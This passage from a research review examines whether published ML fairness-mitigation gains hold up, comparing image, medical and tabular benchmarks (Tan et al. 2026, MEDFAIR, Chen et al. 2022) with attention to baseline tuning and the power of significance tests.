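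*One Model Many Scores* (2023) proposes studying such choices through multiverse analysis. The researcher lists every decision about preparing the data, building the model and evaluating it, then runs the combinations and compares the results. In an example that predicts public health insurance coverage, the same model got very different fairness scores depending on how it was evaluated. A dishonest developer could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair by changing only the evaluation.

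A multiverse analysis could also help explain failed re-runs. If a paper leaves five yes-or-no decisions unstated, there are 32 ways to repeat the experiment, so a mismatch in one of them is weak evidence against the paper. If none of the 32 comes close to the published number, something other than those decisions probably caused the mismatch.

### Is there a survival rate for the whole field?

None of these studies estimates what share of published fairness gains holds up when re-run. The closest figures are the 4 out of 32 and the 8 out of 15, which count working code, and the 14 out of 154, which counts comparisons between methods and baselines on measures that the methods mostly didn't target.

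The three reproductions of single papers do test published gains, but three are far too few to estimate how often such gains hold up. The reproductions supported the main claim about performance and fairness for FairAC, partly supported it for Graphair and did not support it for FairCLIP. Even if the three papers were a random sample, one clear success in three would be consistent with anywhere from 1% to 91% of published gains holding up (exact 95% confidence interval).

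Researchers would need to draw about 100 papers at random to estimate the survival rate to within 10 percentage points. They would also have to decide beforehand what counts as survival, for example a smaller gap than a tuned baseline at equal accuracy, averaged over new splits. Papers without working code would be the hardest to handle. Leaving them out would probably make the rate too high, counting them as failures would make it too low, and reimplementing them would take far more work than the re-runs described here. A study could report the rates from the first two approaches as upper and lower limits, but these would be far apart if only half of the papers had working code.

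## How many methods beat a tuned baseline in large benchmarks

Re-running a single paper's experiments tests whether one gain holds up. A benchmark that runs many methods under one protocol can also test whether their gains hold up when the unconstrained baseline is tuned as carefully as the methods it is compared with. FFB varied only the fairness strength, so it didn't test this. Cruz and Hardt did, but with few mitigation methods and only on tabular data.

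### Fairness without harm

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compares 13 mitigation methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets of about 10,000 to 200,000 images each. Four datasets show people (CelebA, UTKFace, FairFace and Facet), two show skin conditions (HAM10000 and Fitz17k), and Waterbirds shows birds in front of land or water.

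For each method and dataset, a Bayesian search tested 100 to 200 configurations, using earlier results to select later ones. The search covered two optimizers (procedures for updating a network's weights), the learning rate, regularization and the method's own settings. The benchmark took about 1.1 GPU years. Each published result is an average over five runs.

"Without harm" means that no group has a higher expected error than it has under the baseline. An invented example shows how Tan and colleagues classify models by this standard:

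| Model | Accuracy for men (%) | Accuracy for women (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 84 | 6 | |
| A | 91 | 87 | 4 | optimal: both groups do better |
| B | 88 | 86 | 2 | sub-optimal: the worse-off group gains and the other loses |
| C | 86 | 83 | 3 | degradation: both groups do worse |
| D | 92 | 83 | 9 | unwanted: the better-off group gains and the other loses |

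A table that showed only gaps would make model C look like an improvement.

The selected baseline is the configuration closest to an ideal point at which each group has its best validation result. For a mitigation method, the selected model is the one with the smallest accuracy gap in the optimal zone, or in the sub-optimal zone if the optimal one is empty. If both are empty, it is the model in the degradation zone that is closest to the baseline.

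On the test data, both groups did better than under the baseline in 29 of the 90 combinations of method and dataset, and both did worse in 39. The 90 exclude OxonFair on FairFace, because OxonFair can't handle that dataset's seven classes. RandAugment, which randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters the training images, was the only method to help both groups on all seven datasets. FSCL, which trains a network to represent images of the same class similarly across groups, helped both on four, and no other method did so on more than three.

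A method with no effect would help both groups by luck about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more often if the groups' results rise and fall together. Excluding RandAugment, methods helped both groups in 22 of 83 cases (27%), which is little evidence of a general benefit. RandAugment helped both groups in all seven of its cases, which is very unlikely to be luck.

RandAugment's gains were modest, though, and it mostly made the models better for everyone rather than fairer. Accuracy (or AUROC, on the skin datasets) rose by 0.75 points on average, mostly because of FairFace and Fitz17k. The accuracy gap was larger than the baseline's on five of the seven datasets, and the equalized odds gap was smaller on four, although Tan and colleagues say that RandAugment consistently improves parity.

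GapReg, which adds a penalty on the fairness gap to the training loss, never helped both groups. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize wavy hair, it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for the worse-off group and 1.5 points for the other. But it reduced the equalized odds gap from 18.1 to 6.1 points, which someone who wanted equal error rates would probably call a success.

The published averages also show how many methods were both more accurate than the baseline and closer to equalized odds:

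| Dataset | Baseline's equalized odds gap (points) | Methods better on both |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 18.1 | 0 of 13 |
| UTKFace | 2.4 | 0 of 13 |
| FairFace | 3.8 | 0 of 12 |
| Facet | 3.5 | 5 of 13 |
| HAM10000 | 11.8 | 2 of 13 |
| Fitz17k | 5.1 | 6 of 13 |
| Waterbirds | 33.5 | 10 of 13 |

These counts include differences small enough to be chance, but Waterbirds still stands out. It is the only dataset without social groups. Its groups are image backgrounds, which are a misleading clue to the bird's species. Tan and colleagues warn that such datasets may make mitigation look easier than it is.

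Some individual results should be read with caution. On Facet, LAFTR has the highest accuracy, 70.7%, but its standard deviation is 7.5 points. Four runs at about 67.4% and one at about 84% would produce those figures, so its three-point lead over the baseline probably comes from a single unusual run.

Validation results also predicted test results poorly. DFR, which refits only the last layer of a trained network on a small balanced set, was in the optimal zone for all seven datasets on validation data but for only two on test data. Across all the methods, the chosen model stayed in the same zone from validation to test in 49 of the 90 cases.

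### What the significance test could detect

Tan and colleagues ranked the methods on each dataset and applied the Friedman test, followed by the Nemenyi test, which compares every pair of methods by average rank. With k methods and N datasets, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than:

q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

q depends on k and is 3.31 for the 13 versions they ranked (the baseline and 12 mitigation methods, not including OxonFair). With seven datasets, the required distance is 6.9 places.

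The baseline's average rank for accuracy in the published results is about 6.1. A method that came first on every dataset would be only 5.1 places ahead, so the test could not have found any method significantly more accurate than the baseline. The same is true for the equalized odds gap, where the baseline's average rank is 7.5. The lack of significant differences is therefore almost no evidence that the methods are equally good. The size and consistency of the differences on each dataset are more informative.

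Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, without training them on these datasets. On UTKFace, the largest tested model from each of four families was at least four points more accurate than the tuned baseline, and three had smaller accuracy gaps. On CelebA, all four were 3 to 42 points less accurate. Newer models may do better, but these results give no reason to assume that a general model will be fairer than a small one tuned for the task.

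### MEDFAIR and what came after it

MEDFAIR, the medical imaging benchmark by Zong and colleagues, reported in 2022 that no mitigation method was significantly better than ordinary training. It compared ten methods with the baseline on ten datasets that ranged in size from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. The study involved more than 7,000 models, with three random seeds for each experiment.

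Zong and colleagues applied three model-selection rules to ordinarily trained models. One favors the worst-served group, one picks the model with the best overall result, and one picks the model closest to an ideal point. The first rule ranked about 1.5 out of three on average for the worst-served group's AUROC, compared with about 2.5 for the best-overall rule. This difference was significant, but the loss in overall AUROC was not. A researcher could therefore help the worst-served group just by changing the rule for choosing among ordinarily trained models.

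Zong and colleagues then used the worst-group rule for every method and ranked them on each combination of dataset and protected attribute. No method was significantly better than ordinary training in overall AUROC, worst-group AUROC or the gap between groups. This also held when they tested the models on data from a different source, such as another hospital.

Their test was more sensitive than the one in the 2026 benchmark. The ten datasets give up to 20 combinations of dataset and attribute. With 20 combinations and 11 methods, two methods must differ by about 3.4 places in average rank for the difference to be significant. However, the combinations aren't independent, since many of them use the same images with different groups.

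SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many points in training, ranked first for both overall and worst-group AUROC. Like RandAugment, it is a general technique for making models more robust, not a fairness method. Zong and colleagues note that such techniques can improve results for every group and still widen the gap between groups. They suggest that the worst-served group's result may matter more in diagnosis, where diagnosing one patient correctly takes nothing from another, and that the gap may matter more when hospitals ration something scarce, such as intensive care beds.

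*FairMedFM* (2024) extends the comparison to foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted), covering 20 of them, six mitigation algorithms and 17 medical datasets. The re-run of FairCLIP, one method for such models, found no support for its claimed gains. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jones and colleagues that found fair representation learning unhelpful for tasks where performance is what matters.

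On Fitz17k, one of two MEDFAIR skin datasets in the 2026 benchmark, nine of the 13 methods had a higher average AUROC than ordinary training. The best reached 91.7%, compared with 89.7% for the baseline. In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues trained the ordinary model with AdamW and Adagrad, two optimizers that the main search had left out, and both reached 91.4%. Changing the optimizer thus produced most of the apparent gain. The mitigation methods might have improved with these optimizers too, so the experiment doesn't show that they are useless, but it does show that even 100 to 200 trials can leave a baseline undertuned if the search omits an important option.

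### Seventeen methods on tabular data

The results on tabular data are more favorable to mitigation, but they come from a weaker test. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 17 versions of 12 methods with seven types of model on eight tasks from five datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. One method worked for only six tasks, which left 938 combinations. The study repeated each combination on 50 random splits, with 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing.

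Chen and colleagues used default settings for logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests, and four fixed designs for neural networks. Their study therefore shows the effect of adding a mitigation method to a standard model, but not whether tuning that model would have done as well.

Using the Mann–Whitney test, they found a significantly smaller fairness gap in 46% of comparisons on average. The share depended on the measure:

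| Gap | Combinations with a significant reduction |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 59% |
| Equal opportunity | 52% |
| Average odds | 50% |
| Overall error rate | 24% |

Few of the methods aim to equalize overall error rates. Without that measure, the average is 54%.

Averaged over 11 measures, predictive performance fell significantly in 53% of comparisons. For accuracy alone, the share was 66%. Both percentages probably include some differences due to chance, because the test treats the 50 overlapping splits as independent.

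Chen and colleagues also used Fairea to compare each method with a crude baseline, which replaces a growing share of a model's predictions with the most common class. Suppose a model has 85% accuracy and a 16-point demographic parity gap, and always predicting "no", the most common class, would be right 76% of the time. Replacing a random half of the model's predictions with "no" gives 80.5% accuracy and an 8-point gap. By this standard, a mitigation method with the same 8-point gap has a good trade-off if its accuracy is 82% and a poor one if it is 79%.

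Both performance (accuracy or another measure) and fairness got worse in 25% of runs. Each single run was compared with the average of the original models, so a method that did nothing would also score worse on both about a quarter of the time if its random errors in performance and fairness were unrelated. The differences between methods are more convincing. Reweighing improved both or had a good trade-off in 77% of runs and made both worse in 12%, while one version of a postprocessing method that tries to preserve calibrated scores made both worse in 68%.

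*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later study with the same lead author, applied eight methods to 44 tasks from the same five datasets to see which groups gained and which lost. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose with a large effect size in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the advantaged group's rate fell with a large effect size in 31.3% to 62.5%. So on tabular data, the methods often moved favorable decisions from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged group. Earlier studies of images and text had found that such methods mainly made results worse for the advantaged group without helping the disadvantaged group.

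*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that traditional mitigation methods consistently did better on tabular data than newer methods based on language models. The newer methods try to make predictions fairer through the wording of the prompt and the choice of examples in it.

### The results side by side

| Benchmark | Data | Tuning | Repeats | Test used | Methods or cases with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
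| Tan and colleagues, 2026 | 7 image datasets | 100 to 200 trials per method and dataset | 5 runs | Friedman and Nemenyi | both groups better in 29 of 90 cases (32%); 1 of 13 methods on every dataset |
| Zong and colleagues, 2022 | 10 medical image datasets | hyperparameter search, one selection rule for all methods | 3 seeds | Friedman and Nemenyi | 0 of 10 methods significantly better than the baseline |
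| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | 5 tabular datasets, 8 tasks | default or fixed model settings | 50 splits | Mann–Whitney | smaller gap in 46% of comparisons; worse performance in 53% |

The last column measures something different in each row, so averaging it would be meaningless. The 32% is the share of cases where both groups' performance improved, including cases where the difference wasn't significant or the gap didn't shrink. The 46% is the share of cases where a gap shrank significantly, including cases where both groups' performance fell. The zero is the number of methods that passed a test across many datasets, and methods that failed it may still have improved something.

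A pooled figure would also mostly reflect the larger study. Chen and colleagues made 3,752 comparisons, testing 938 combinations on four fairness measures. Adding the 90 cases from the 2026 benchmark would leave the share between 45% and 47%, however the methods had performed on images. The baselines also differ, and a method can beat a default random forest more easily than a network chosen from 100 or more configurations.

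### Where mitigation clearly helped

The clearest improvements came where the baseline had a large fairness gap. On Waterbirds, DFR reduced the equalized odds gap from 33.5 to 2.2 points and raised accuracy from 85.6% to 89.8%. OxonFair, which sets group thresholds, reduced the gap to 5.0 points and raised accuracy to 90.3%. A larger ordinary network was about as accurate as these methods, but its gap was around 19 points, so a better-tuned baseline probably wouldn't have matched them. On UTKFace, where the baseline's gap was only 2.4 points, the best method reduced it by half a point, which is within the variation between runs.

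Accuracy rose along with fairness on Waterbirds because the test images have equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, so a model that stops relying on the background makes fewer mistakes. GapReg had no such advantage on CelebA, where the training and test images come from the same random division of the data. If hair type differs between the groups in both sets, using that difference helps accuracy, and a method that suppresses it will usually reduce accuracy.

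Methods also did best on the measure they were built to improve. Chen and colleagues tested versions of reject option classification, which changes uncertain decisions in favor of the disadvantaged group. The version aimed at demographic parity worsened both accuracy and the demographic parity gap in 1.3% of runs. When they measured the same method by average odds, accuracy and fairness both got worse in 22.6% of runs.

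Reweighing is the best example of a method that works fairly widely. Chen and colleagues suggest that it preserves performance because it doesn't change the features or labels of the training examples. However, its 77% figure comes from models with default or fixed settings, and a baseline tuned for fairness might have achieved part of the same gain.
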